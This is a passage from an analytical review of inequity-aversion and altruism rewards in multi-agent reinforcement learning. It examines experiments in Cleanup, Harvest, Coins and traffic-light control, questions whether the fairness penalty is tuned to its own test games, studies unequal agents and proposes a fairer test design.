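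The same pattern appears in Cleanup, where Mohamed and colleagues trained benevolent agents that earned more than inequity-averse agents but left the poorest member of their group with nothing.

### Combining altruism with fairness

*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* tries to get both a high total and an even split. The paper went online in July 2026 but carries a reference to a 2022 conference, which explains its older comparison methods. For two agents, Wei and colleagues use

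u = [s Rₛₑₗբ^ρ + (1 − s) Rₒₜₕₑᵣ^ρ]^(1/ρ),

where each R is an agent's discounted future return. Economists call this a constant elasticity of substitution function. The weight s controls altruism, as before, and ρ controls the taste for equality. At ρ = 1 the formula is an ordinary weighted sum. As ρ falls, a low return for either agent pulls the score down more, and at very large negative values only the poorer agent's return counts. (The paper describes ρ = 0 as the setting that ignores inequality, but that is true of ρ = 1.)

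With the Cleanup settings of s = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2, the score is 10 if both agents get 10. If the agent gets 20 and its partner gets nothing, the score is only 0.05, whereas a weighted sum would give 6. But lowering both agents' returns never raises the score as long as the returns stay positive. If A in the three-agent example used these settings and split the remaining weight equally between B and C, returns of 6, 9, 9 would score highest, at 8.0. The other outcomes would score 6.6 for 12, 5, 5; 4 for 4, 4, 4; and 2.4 for 0, 14, 14.

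The formula handles losses less well. Wei and colleagues apply it separately to positive and negative returns and subtract one result from the other. Two losses of 10 then score −10, but a loss of 20 for the agent and none for its partner scores −0.05. So the agent prefers very unequal losses to equal ones, although it prefers equal gains. This probably mattered little in the experiments because the agents soon stopped fining each other.

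Using future returns also changes what an agent learns from cleaning the river. The 2018 penalty compares rewards that agents have already collected, whereas this method credits each action with what both agents earn afterwards, including the apples a partner eats because the river is clean.

Wei and colleagues tested pairs of agents in Cleanup with a cleaning beam that failed half the time, which made it hard for one agent to keep the river clean alone. They trained ten pairs of each kind. They counted an agent as a cleaner if it used the beam at least 50 times per episode.

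| Agents | Both clean | Reward per step | Equality of rewards | Cleaning actions per step | Equality of cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness | 9 of 10 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.74 |
| Group reward | 0 of 10 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Inequity-averse | 2 of 10 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Self-interested | 0 of 10 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0 |

The most informative comparison is with a group reward. This is the same formula with s = 0.5 and ρ = 1, because the average of two agents' future returns equals the future return from their average reward. Pairs with the combined preference and pairs with a group reward cleaned about equally often, but with a group reward one agent did all the cleaning and the other ate nearly all the apples. The combined preference spread the work and raised the reward by about 70 per cent. Its advantage was smaller with a reliable beam, when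 both agents cleaned in six of ten runs, compared with three of ten for inequity aversion.

The comparison with inequity aversion is harder to interpret because the new agents consider future outcomes while the inequity-averse agents consider past ones, and because Wei and colleagues report tuning the preference settings only for the new agents.

In Harvest, pairs with the combined preference scored 0.72 per step, compared with 0.58 for the group reward, 0.49 for selfish agents and 0.43 for inequity aversion. Selfish and inequity-averse pairs reached about 0.72 early in training, then declined as they learned to strip the map, while pairs with the combined preference kept improving. With only one run per method, the order of the three lower scores could easily be due to chance.

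Separate tests of altruism and fairness suggest that they have different effects. When Wei and colleagues made agents in Cleanup more altruistic by lowering s from 0.9 to 0.1, the agents cleaned more, but at the lowest values of s both rewards and work became very unequal. Strengthening the preference for fairness by lowering ρ from 1 to −0.2 hardly changed the total amount of cleaning but divided it more evenly. In Harvest, stronger altruism prevented the late decline. Lowering ρ from 1 to −1 made no significant difference in groups of five, and even ρ = −10 only partly prevented the decline.

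The main limit of these results is that nearly all the comparisons used two agents. Wei and colleagues expect learning to slow when other agents' rewards depend little on an agent's own actions, which is more likely in larger groups. Their agents also rarely punish free riders. Every agent in a group had the same preferences, so the experiments do not show how the new agents would perform among selfish ones.

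### Why not maximise the group's total?

If altruism accounts for most of the cooperation, it is harder to avoid the NeurIPS reviewer's question of why a designer who controls every agent should not simply maximise the group's total reward. Later experiments make it possible to judge Hughes and colleagues' replies.

One objection to a group reward is that it produces idle agents. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with a football team rewarded for its goals. When the weaker of two players shoots, the team usually does worse than if the better player had shot, so the weaker player learns to stop shooting and never improves.

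The pairs with only one cleaner show that the problem is real, but there are ways to address it without a fairness penalty. Sunehag and colleagues kept the team reward and trained a network to split the team's expected reward into a part for each agent, based on what that agent observes. This worked much better in their two-player tasks. Partial sharing is even simpler. In seven of the nine games that Guo and colleagues tested, some level of partial sharing gave the best result or came within 5 per cent of it. The open Harvest map was one of the two exceptions, so keeping some individual reward is not always an improvement.

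The privacy argument also counts against the 2018 penalty. If anything, it favours the group reward, because an agent learning from the group's total needs only that one number.

Hughes and colleagues also argued that agents trained on a collective reward become too dependent on their training partners. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) tested this by grouping trained agents with unfamiliar partners in more than 80 scenarios. Agents trained on collective reward often coped less well than those trained on individual reward. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) warns more generally that apparent progress may come from agents "increasingly overfit to one another's behavior".

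This supports the 2018 argument, with two reservations. The score counts only what the tested agents earn, so an agent that gives up reward to help strangers gets no credit for what they gain. Leibo and colleagues also draw agents at random from the trained population, which deliberately penalises fixed roles, because a population of specialist cleaners and eaters will sometimes produce a group with no cleaner. Inequity-averse agents could fail for the same reason, since two of the five did most of the cleaning in the 2018 groups. The finding that group rewards generalise worse than selfish ones does not show that a fairness penalty generalises better than either.

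The remaining reply is that Hughes and colleagues wanted to explain how cooperation emerges. That is a good reason not to give every agent the group's reward. It is a weaker reason to choose inequity aversion over a weighted sum of the agents' rewards, because the designer has to build in either preference, and laboratory studies find both in people.

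## Unequal agents and the charge that the remedy fits its own tests

If designers have to build in a social preference either way, they will want one that works in more than a couple of games. One NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Hughes and colleagues doubted that the fairness penalty would, writing that the experiments did not convincingly show a benefit "beyond selected games in selected settings" and that the results looked like "cherry-picking".

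### How the games favour the penalty

The experiments give some support to the charge that the remedy fits its own tests. Hughes and colleagues tested two penalties in two main games, and each penalty helped mostly in a different game. Someone facing a third game would not know which penalty to use. The researchers also chose the penalty weights by trying a range of values in the same games that produced the results.

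Some features of the games also help. Aversion to being behind supports cooperation only through punishment, and the fining beam takes 50 units from its target for each unit it takes from the sender. If a hit took one unit from each agent, the gap between them would stay the same, and the formula would give the sender no reason to fire.

The agents in each game also have the same abilities and get the same reward for an apple. An agent with more reward than the others has therefore usually eaten more apples, and in these games eating more tends to go with overharvesting or leaving the cleaning to others. A gap in reward is a fair sign of bad behaviour in Cleanup and Harvest, but it may not be elsewhere. The agents can also see everyone's smoothed rewards, an advantage that *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* does not give its agents.

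Later researchers have not found one setting that suits every game. Demir and colleagues settled on α = 3 and β = 0.05 for a ten-agent version of Harvest, but on α = 0.05 and β = 0.1 for Coins, a game in which two players collect coloured coins. The best α they found differed by a factor of 60, even with the same smoothing in both games. Mohamed and colleagues settled on a much larger β for Escape Room than for Cleanup. McKee and colleagues warn that the best settings for social value orientation may differ between their two games.

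### Replies to the charge

Hughes and colleagues offer a rule in their supplement for choosing the penalty before the experiment, which would answer much of the charge that the remedy is fitted to its tests. Aversion to being ahead should work if agents first learn behaviour that produces several cooperators, because the penalty can then keep them cooperating. Aversion to being behind should work if agents learn to defect first, because punishers then have defectors to punish. By their account, cooperation comes first in Cleanup and defection comes first in Harvest.

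The rule was proposed alongside the results it explains, so it still needs a test on other games. It is also unclear how to apply it. Agents in Cleanup clean early on partly because they fire their beams at random, but random behaviour looks fairly cooperative in a commons game too. Perolat and colleagues' agents did better when they moved at random than after they first learned to find apples quickly. If random behaviour counts as the starting point, both games arguably begin with cooperation.

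Escape Room gives the rule some support. If five agents choose at random among the lever, the door and staying put, at least three pull the lever on about 21 per cent of steps. The rule therefore points to aversion to being ahead, which is what worked. But Mohamed and colleagues tuned the weights on that game, and it has no beam to make aversion to being behind useful.

Hughes and colleagues also call the penalty's success "task-conditional" and never claimed that it works everywhere. This fairly answers the accusation of overclaiming but does not resolve the reviewer's doubt about other games.

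After reading the response, the reviewer agreed with a colleague that the method could apply to a wide range of problems, and evidently raised the score. The reviewer also liked the new introduction, but still did not see why the lines in the theory's Schelling diagram should be straight. The published paper has the same two main games, along with the three small button games, so the new score is not evidence that the penalty works in other games.

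Theory offers a further reply for games between equals. In a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, let T be the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R the payoff for mutual cooperation, and S the payoff for cooperating against a defector. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) gives the critical weight on being ahead as

β = (T − R)/(T − S).

Above this value, a player whose partner cooperates prefers to cooperate too. The critical weight depends on the game: it is 0.4 if T, R and S are 5, 3 and 0, and 0.2 if R rises to 4. Demir and colleagues count a game as a social dilemma only if mutual cooperation pays better than taking turns to exploit each other, so that 2R > T + S. The critical weight is then always below one half, so a β of 0.5 would make mutual cooperation stable in every such game between two equal players.

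In a public goods game with n players, the corresponding weight is 1 − 1/n, or 0.8 for a group of five, because the group gains only if each token returns more than 1/n to its contributor. So a designer could in principle set one weight for many games. The group would still have to reach cooperation in the first place, and in games played over time the designer would also have to set the smoothing.

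There is also some evidence from a new game, Coins, where Demir and colleagues tuned the penalty for two equal players and it worked better than the best version of social value orientation. In their version of Harvest, with ten equal agents, agents with the penalty did better than agents without it. Their learning method differed from the 2018 one, and their beam removes its target from the game for 25 steps instead of imposing a fine. The 50-unit fine is therefore not the only reason for the penalty's success in Harvest, although that success did depend on tuning.

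### Reusing weights without a new search

A harder test is to choose the weights in one setting and use them in another. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* took the 2018 weight on being ahead and reused it in small Cleanup maps with two agents. The inequity-averse agents found apples but competed for them, and collected significantly less than agents that could learn to give each other rewards. The milder smoothing in that experiment may have made the penalty too weak.

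Alamiyan-Harandi, Hassanjani and Ramazi (2023), in *Kindness in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, reused a weight of 0.05 in an open version of both original games. Their own method multiplies each comparison by an estimate of the other agent's intention, based on how much that agent's action changed the situation. The table gives the average collective reward near the end of training.

| Agents | Cleanup, 5 agents | Harvest, 4 agents |
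|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 470.9 | 622.2 |
| Inequity-averse | 401.6 | 494.7 |
| Inequity-averse, adjusted for intention | 757.4 | 678.5 |

The ordinary penalty lowered the return by 15 per cent in Cleanup and 20 per cent in Harvest. It is hard to tell which penalty this was, because the text calls it an aversion to being ahead, but in the formula the weight of 0.05 multiplies the gap when an agent is behind. If the formula is right, the weight was a hundredth of the α that worked best in 2018. The averages come from seven runs in Cleanup and five in Harvest, and the results table doesn't show how much the runs varied.

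*Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang and Lu, 2019) used inequity aversion as a comparison method in three quite different games. In one, four agents share a small grid with a single resource, and whichever agent occupies it gets a reward of 1 at each step. Jiang and Lu report that their own method balanced fairness and efficiency significantly better than the methods they compared it with. But their formula for inequity aversion compares unsmoothed rewards. The agent on the resource gets 1 − β and each of the others gets −α/3, so with any β below 1 an agent always prefers to occupy the resource, no matter how long it has already been there. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about the 2018 penalty.

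The most encouraging example of transfer comes from traffic lights. In *Inequity aversion reduces travel time in the traffic light control problem*, each agent controls one junction and gets a higher reward when the queues there are shorter. The researchers tried 121 pairs of weights on traffic data from 16 junctions in Hangzhou, then used the best pair on 12 junctions in Jinan with less than half as much traffic.

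| Agents | Average travel time in Hangzhou (seconds) | In Jinan |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 349.1 | 314.9 |
| Penalty for being ahead only | 320.7 | 322.7 |
| Best pair from Hangzhou, α = 0.6 and β = −0.2 | 309.1 | 292.9 |

The best pair of weights cut travel time by 11 per cent in Hangzhou and by 7 per cent in Jinan, so the Hangzhou result is unlikely to be just a lucky pick from 121 pairs. But the pair's β is negative, which gives an agent a bonus for being ahead, so these weights do not describe an aversion to inequality in Fehr and Schmidt's sense. The ordinary penalty for being ahead helped in Hangzhou but made traffic slightly slower in Jinan.

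The researchers suggest that if both the leading and the trailing agents lose reward, every agent tries to change, and the group may lose the useful behaviour of its best performers. Traffic lights also cannot fine one another, so a penalty for being behind can only push an agent to improve its own junction. A simpler problem may be that a busy junction will usually have longer queues than a quiet one however well its lights work, so a gap in reward is a poor guide to which agent should change.

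### A dilemma between unequal players

Demir and colleagues studied this problem experimentally. They call a social dilemma asymmetric if the players get different rewards for the same combination of choices. Their example is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one prisoner has a previous conviction, which adds five years to any sentence. Cooperating means staying silent, and each year in prison counts as −1. In the table, the first number in each pair is the reward of the prisoner with no previous conviction.

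| Who stays silent | Rewards | First offender's lead | Rewards scaled to each player's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −1, −6 | 5 | 0.67, 0.67 |
| Only the first offender | −3, −5 | 2 | 0, 1 |
| Only the repeat offender | 0, −8 | 8 | 1, 0 |
| Neither | −2, −7 | 5 | 0.33, 0.33 |

Each prisoner serves one year less by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both stay silent than if both confess. Suppose the repeat offender exploits the first offender by confessing while the first offender stays silent. The first offender gets −3 and the repeat offender gets −5. The fairness formula compares these payoffs directly, so it penalizes the exploited player for guilt and the betrayer for envy.

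Under the formula, any aversion to being behind strengthens the repeat offender's incentive to confess. By confessing, this player gains 1 and narrows the gap by 3, for a total gain of 1 + 3α. The weight on being ahead has no effect because the repeat offender is behind in all four outcomes. Therefore, no pair of positive weights can make silence the better choice for this player.

The first offender has the opposite incentive, because confessing gains 1 but widens the lead by 3. If β is above 1/3, the first offender stays silent even when the other confesses, and serves three years while the other serves five. The total of eight years is one less than if both confessed and one more than if both stayed silent, but the first offender serves a year longer than if both had confessed. In a game between equals, the same weight would have made mutual cooperation stable.

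Demir and colleagues do not consider that outcome fair, though some people will, since it brings the sentences closer together. They think fairness should reflect how each player has behaved, given the options that player had. Their approach puts equity, which allows for differences in circumstances, ahead of equality of reward.

### Unequal agents in Coins and Harvest

In the standard version of Coins, a red and a blue agent share a grid with at most one coin at a time. Any coin gives 1 to the agent that takes it, but taking a coin of the other agent's colour also makes the other agent lose 2. If both take every coin they can reach, each collects half of all coins and loses 2 on a quarter of all coins, so its gains and losses cancel. If both take only coins of their own colour, they steadily gain reward.

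In the unequal version, the high-reward agent gets 1.5 for a coin and the low-reward agent gets 0.5. The victim's loss also grows with the value of its own coins, so the low-reward agent can reduce its partner's reward by 3, while the high-reward agent can reduce its partner's by only 1. The next table applies the original penalty with the weights Demir and colleagues chose for equal agents. It assumes that neither agent is ahead at the start and that neither takes another coin soon after the theft. With γλ = 0.891, the total penalty is then about 0.92 times the lead the theft creates.

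| Agent that takes the other's coin | Its reward | Other agent's loss | Total penalty | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-reward | 0.5 | 3 | 3.21 | −2.71 |
| Standard | 1 | 2 | 2.75 | −1.75 |
| High-reward | 1.5 | 1 | 2.29 | −0.79 |

The penalty still discourages theft in every case, but it discourages the high-reward agent least. This fits the results, in which the original penalty led to some cooperation in the unequal game but worked less well than the revised version, particularly for the high-reward agent.

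In Harvest, Demir and colleagues combined five agents that get a reward of 1.5 per apple with five that get 0.5. Under the original penalty, the low-reward agents stopped moving and the high-reward agents collected the remaining apples. If all ten behave equally well and each eats one apple every ten steps, a low-reward agent earns 0.05 per step, but its smoothed reward is about 0.92 below that of each high-reward agent. With α = 3, its penalty is 3 × 5/9 × 0.92, or about 1.5 per step, which is about thirty times what it earns.

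These agents probably stopped because the constant penalty hid the effects of individual actions, so they never learned what would help. A large penalty alone does not explain it, because standing still was probably a poor choice under the formula. Eating an apple would have reduced the penalty. Removing a high-reward agent with the beam would also have reduced it, because a smoothed reward loses about 94 per cent of its value in 25 steps. A much smaller α might have avoided the collapse.

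Agents with a target angle of 45° in the same game did respond as the prisoners' example suggests. High-reward and low-reward agents used the beam about equally often, but the high-reward agents spent more time out of the game. Demir and colleagues conclude that low-reward agents were targeting them, since removing a richer agent narrowed the reward gap.

In a version of Harvest that tested differences in ability, half the agents had a wider beam and the apples were worth the same to everyone. The original penalty raised returns and reduced conflict compared with no penalty, but it widened the difference in outcomes between the two types of agent.

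Inequality does not always do this much harm. Mohamed and colleagues doubled the value of apples for two of the five agents in Cleanup but kept the weights they had chosen for equal agents. With the 2018 penalty, the poorest agent still did no worse than in the equal game, while the high-value agents ended with about twice the return. The penalty was weak, and Mohamed and colleagues suggest that a stronger one on being ahead might have responded to the difference in value. The contrast with Harvest suggests that the danger lies mainly in a large α, which penalises disadvantaged agents for a gap they can't close.

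### Three changes to the penalty

Demir and colleagues first scale each agent's smoothed reward to its own range. If eᵢ is the current value and the minimum and maximum are the lowest and highest values so far, the scaled value is

êᵢ = (eᵢ − eᵢᵐⁱⁿ)/(eᵢᵐᵃˣ − eᵢᵐⁱⁿ).

The penalty then compares these scaled values, while the ordinary reward stays as it was. In the prisoners' example, both players have a range of 3, and scaling gives them the same set of values. The betrayer has 1 and the victim 0, so the penalties fall on the right players. But the gaps are also a third as large, so the β needed to resist confessing rises from 1/3 to 1. Mutual confession remains stable, as it does between equals.

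Scaling also takes a position on what is fair. Suppose the two kinds of agent in Harvest have 12 apples to divide:

| Division | Low-reward agent | High-reward agent | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rewards | 9 apples, worth 4.5 | 3 apples, worth 4.5 | 9 |
| Equal apples | 6 apples, worth 3 | 6 apples, worth 9 | 12 |
| Largest total | None | 12 apples, worth 18 | 18 |

The original formula imposes no penalty when agents earn equal rewards. The scaled formula imposes none when they collect equal numbers of apples, provided each agent's range is proportional to what an apple is worth to it. Demir and colleagues compare their approach to progressive taxation, which taxes higher earners at higher rates. Scaling alone works differently, since it can leave one agent earning three times as much as another without any penalty.

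The range also reflects what an agent has experienced, which may be less than what it could have achieved. An agent that others have always exploited may never have had a smoothed reward above 2. When it reaches 2 it scores 1, while an agent that has fallen from 10 to 5 scores 0.5, so the poorer agent appears to be ahead. The formula doesn't distinguish between a low range caused by a natural disadvantage and one caused by bad treatment. A permanent cleaner in Cleanup could easily be in this position, but Demir and colleagues did not test that game.

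A single extreme event can also distort the scale. If the 2018 fine once took an agent down to −50 and its best value is 10, every value between 0 and 10 falls in the top sixth of its range. This problem did not arise in the experiments because the beam in their version of Harvest imposes no fine.

The second change multiplies both weights, α and β, by a number for each type of agent. Agents with an advantage or a greater effect on their surroundings are supposed to get a higher number, and this is the part that resembles progressive taxation. Demir and colleagues set the numbers by hand:

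| Game | First type | Second type |
|---|---|---|
| Coins, unequal rewards | Low-reward: 4 | High-reward: 12 |
| Coins, unequal effects | Standard: 13.5 | Changes which coins appear: 8 |
| Harvest, unequal rewards | Low-reward: 4 | High-reward: 6 |
| Harvest, unequal beams | Standard: 4 | Wide beam: 6 |

The numbers for Harvest follow the principle, but those for Coins are harder to justify. The low-reward agent can do three times as much damage as its partner by taking a coin, yet its number is a third of its partner's. In the other version of Coins, only one agent can change which coins appear. When it takes the other's coin, only coins of its own colour appear for the next 25 steps. This agent has the greater effect on its surroundings but the lower number, though its theft may mainly hurt itself, since the other agent can take those coins. Even standard agents have numbers well above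 1, perhaps to make up for the smaller gaps that scaling produces. The paper doesn't give a rule for choosing these numbers in a new game, and it leaves learning them automatically to future work.

The third change concerns what agents know about each other's rewards. Each agent keeps an estimate of every other agent's scaled reward, along with the time it was last updated. It gets the current value for any agent within its 11-by-11 view. For an agent out of view, it copies the most recent estimate held by any agent it can see. If A meets B at step 100, and B last saw C at step 95, A learns C's scaled reward as of step 95.

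Old estimates can be wrong, because at this rate of smoothing an agent that stops eating loses 90 per cent of its smoothed reward in 20 steps. In Harvest, the average age of the estimates soon settled at a low level as agents moved around and met. The agents still reveal their rewards to others nearby, so the change addresses distance more than privacy.

Jiang and Lu had already used local messages for a simpler purpose, estimating the group's average. Each agent repeatedly moves its estimate towards those of its neighbours. Suppose A, B and C stand in a line, with B in the middle, and their estimates are 4, 10 and 1. After one exchange they become 6, 5 and 4, already close to the true average of 5. This needs less communication, but an average isn't enough for Fehr and Schmidt's formula, which compares an agent with each of the others separately.

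### Results of the revised penalty

With all three changes, both agents in the unequal version of Coins learned to collect only their own colour, and they learned it faster than under the original penalty. In Harvest with unequal rewards, both types of agent took part in the harvest, used the beam less and spread their eating more evenly over the episode. The revised penalty also removed most of the difference between agents with narrow and wide beams. Demir and colleagues ran ten trials of each method.

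The researchers tested the changes only together, so the results do not show how much each one contributed. In Coins, an agent sees the whole grid and does not need second-hand estimates, so the improvement there must come from the scaling, the hand-set numbers or both. In Harvest with unequal beams, the two types of agent had similar ranges of smoothed reward, so correcting for different ranges can't explain much of the gain. The researchers also did not compare the revised penalty with a version that had the first two changes and full information, which would have shown how much local sharing reduces performance.

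The comparison also favours the revised method because of how the weights were set. Demir and colleagues tuned α and β for the original penalty on games between equals, then used them unchanged in the unequal games. The revised penalty had the same α and β plus a separate multiplier for each type of agent. The results are therefore good evidence that weights chosen for equals may not carry over to unequal agents, but weaker evidence that the original formula would fail with weights chosen for the unequal games. The revised penalty is also open to the reviewer's objection, since it has more numbers to fit to each game than the original.

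### What a fair test would require

A test that answered the charge would fix the weights in advance, use games that played no part in choosing them, and include unequal agents. None of the existing experiments does all of this with an actual aversion to inequality:

| Experiment | Weights carried over | New game | Unequal agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* | Yes | No, smaller Cleanup maps | No |
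| Alamiyan-Harandi and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Traffic lights in Jinan | Yes, but with a bonus for being ahead | New city, same task | Yes |
| Mohamed and colleagues, apples worth 1 or 2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Demir and colleagues, original penalty | Yes | No, unequal versions of the tuning games | Yes |

Guo and colleagues already provide a suite of games suitable for such a test, including both public goods and commons dilemmas. Their published comparisons cover social value orientation but not inequity aversion. Researchers could choose the weights in Cleanup and Harvest, then use them unchanged in the suite. Multiplying every reward in a game by ten would not require new weights, because the penalties would grow by the same factor. However, smoothing is applied at each step, so its effect would depend on the speed of the game. It would be better to fix in advance how the smoothing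 depends on the usual time between rewards than to copy a number such as 0.975.

Researchers could use one pair of weights everywhere, or they could apply the rule from Hughes and colleagues. For the second option, they would first train selfish agents in each new game and use a definition written beforehand to record whether those agents start out cooperating or defecting. They would then use the rule to choose the penalty before any inequity-averse agent had played.

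The set should include games without a beam and games where agents lose more reward for punishing others. It should also include some with no dilemma, such as a field where apples regrow at the same rate whatever anyone does. If a penalty makes agents refuse apples there, it does harm that might go unnoticed in Cleanup and Harvest. For unequal agents, the researchers would have to decide beforehand whether they want equal rewards, equal use of the resource or the largest total reward, because a method can succeed by one of these standards and fail by another.

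Rival methods should be treated the same way. A weighted sum of rewards would get one fixed weight, chosen in the same two games with the same number of trials. The comparison should also include the control from Mohamed and colleagues that only rescales an agent's own reward. The results should include every run, even those where an agent never learns to eat.

The choice of test partners can also decide which method looks best. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) trained agents to respond to populations with different preferences, then tested them with unfamiliar partners. Those trained with a variety of social value orientations did best on average in a Stag Hunt. In Chicken, where each player wants to exploit a cooperator but mutual defection is worst for both, agents trained with selfish partners did best, largely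 because most of the test partners tended to defect. A fair test of inequity aversion would therefore fix the mix of partners in advance and report results with cooperative and selfish partners separately.
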